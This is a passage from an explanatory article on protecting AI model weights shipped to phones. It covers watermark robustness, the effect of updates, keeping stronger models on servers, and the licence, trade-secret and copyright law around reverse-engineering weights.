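A watermark can also record when and where someone copied a model. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message with this information in one layer by slightly changing many randomly chosen weights. Adding it took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3 percent of the hidden bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the complete message.

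That is a fairly mild test, since their own repair training for compressed models used at least 40 times as many tokens. They didn't test the watermark against deliberate removal or the heavy compression they expect thieves to use. The margin for error is also narrow. The code adds 64 check bits to 447 message bits, enough to correct about seven wrong bits, or 1.4 percent. It would usually fail at an error rate close to 3 percent.

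Phone models would need a different watermark, because rounding to 2 bits would erase most small changes. The maker could choose which of two neighbouring values to use for certain weights, slightly reducing accuracy. But if every phone gets the same file, the watermark can show which version of the model someone copied but not which phone it came from. Marking every customer's file differently would make updates more complicated, and two thieves could compare their copies to find the marked weights.

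### Updates and stronger models on servers

Updates can't delete a stolen copy, but they can fix a weakness that an attacker found with the old weights, at least on phones that still receive updates, and they make the stolen copy outdated. Google released the first Gemma 3 models in March 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026. In those 13 months, an open phone-sized model caught up with one that had ten times as many parameters. If progress continues at that rate, a stolen general-purpose phone model will be worth little after about a year. A model fine-tuned on private data may keep its value longer.

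Anyone who extracted one version of a model can probably extract an updated version in the same way, unless the maker also improves the protection. Keeping the most valuable model off phones is more reliable than updating it. Apple uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and tasks that involve tools, and because that model runs in the cloud, its weights can't be extracted from an iPhone. Apple reports that it scores 14 percent higher in mathematics than the company's ordinary server model.

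### Licences and the law

Apple's software licence forbids users to decompile, disassemble or reverse-engineer its software, so Simon opened no model files. A thief is less likely to obey such terms, so the licence may discourage published research more than secret copying. It still gives Apple grounds to sue violators it can identify.

Trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, which fits unpublished weights well. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A company that sends readable weights to millions of customers may have trouble showing that it did. Under the act, reverse engineering is not in itself an improper way to learn a secret. The European Union's directive of the same year also lets people take apart products they lawfully possess, unless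 a valid contract or other obligation prevents them. A company would therefore have a much stronger case against someone who broke into its servers than against a customer who examined a phone. The case against the customer may depend largely on whether the licence is enforceable.

It is less clear whether copyright protects weights at all, and the question does not seem to have been settled. A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. That case concerned a picture made by an automated process, which is also how a model's weights are set. A company could reply that its employees chose the data, the architecture and the training method, but a court might still decide that those choices don't count as authorship of the weights.

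US law separately forbids bypassing technical protections that control access to copyrighted works, with some exceptions for security research. Apple's operating system is copyrighted, so breaking its encryption to reach a model might be illegal even if the weights have no copyright. Encrypting the weights can therefore help a company in court even if it doesn't stop a skilled phone owner. It is also evidence that the company tried to keep the weights secret.
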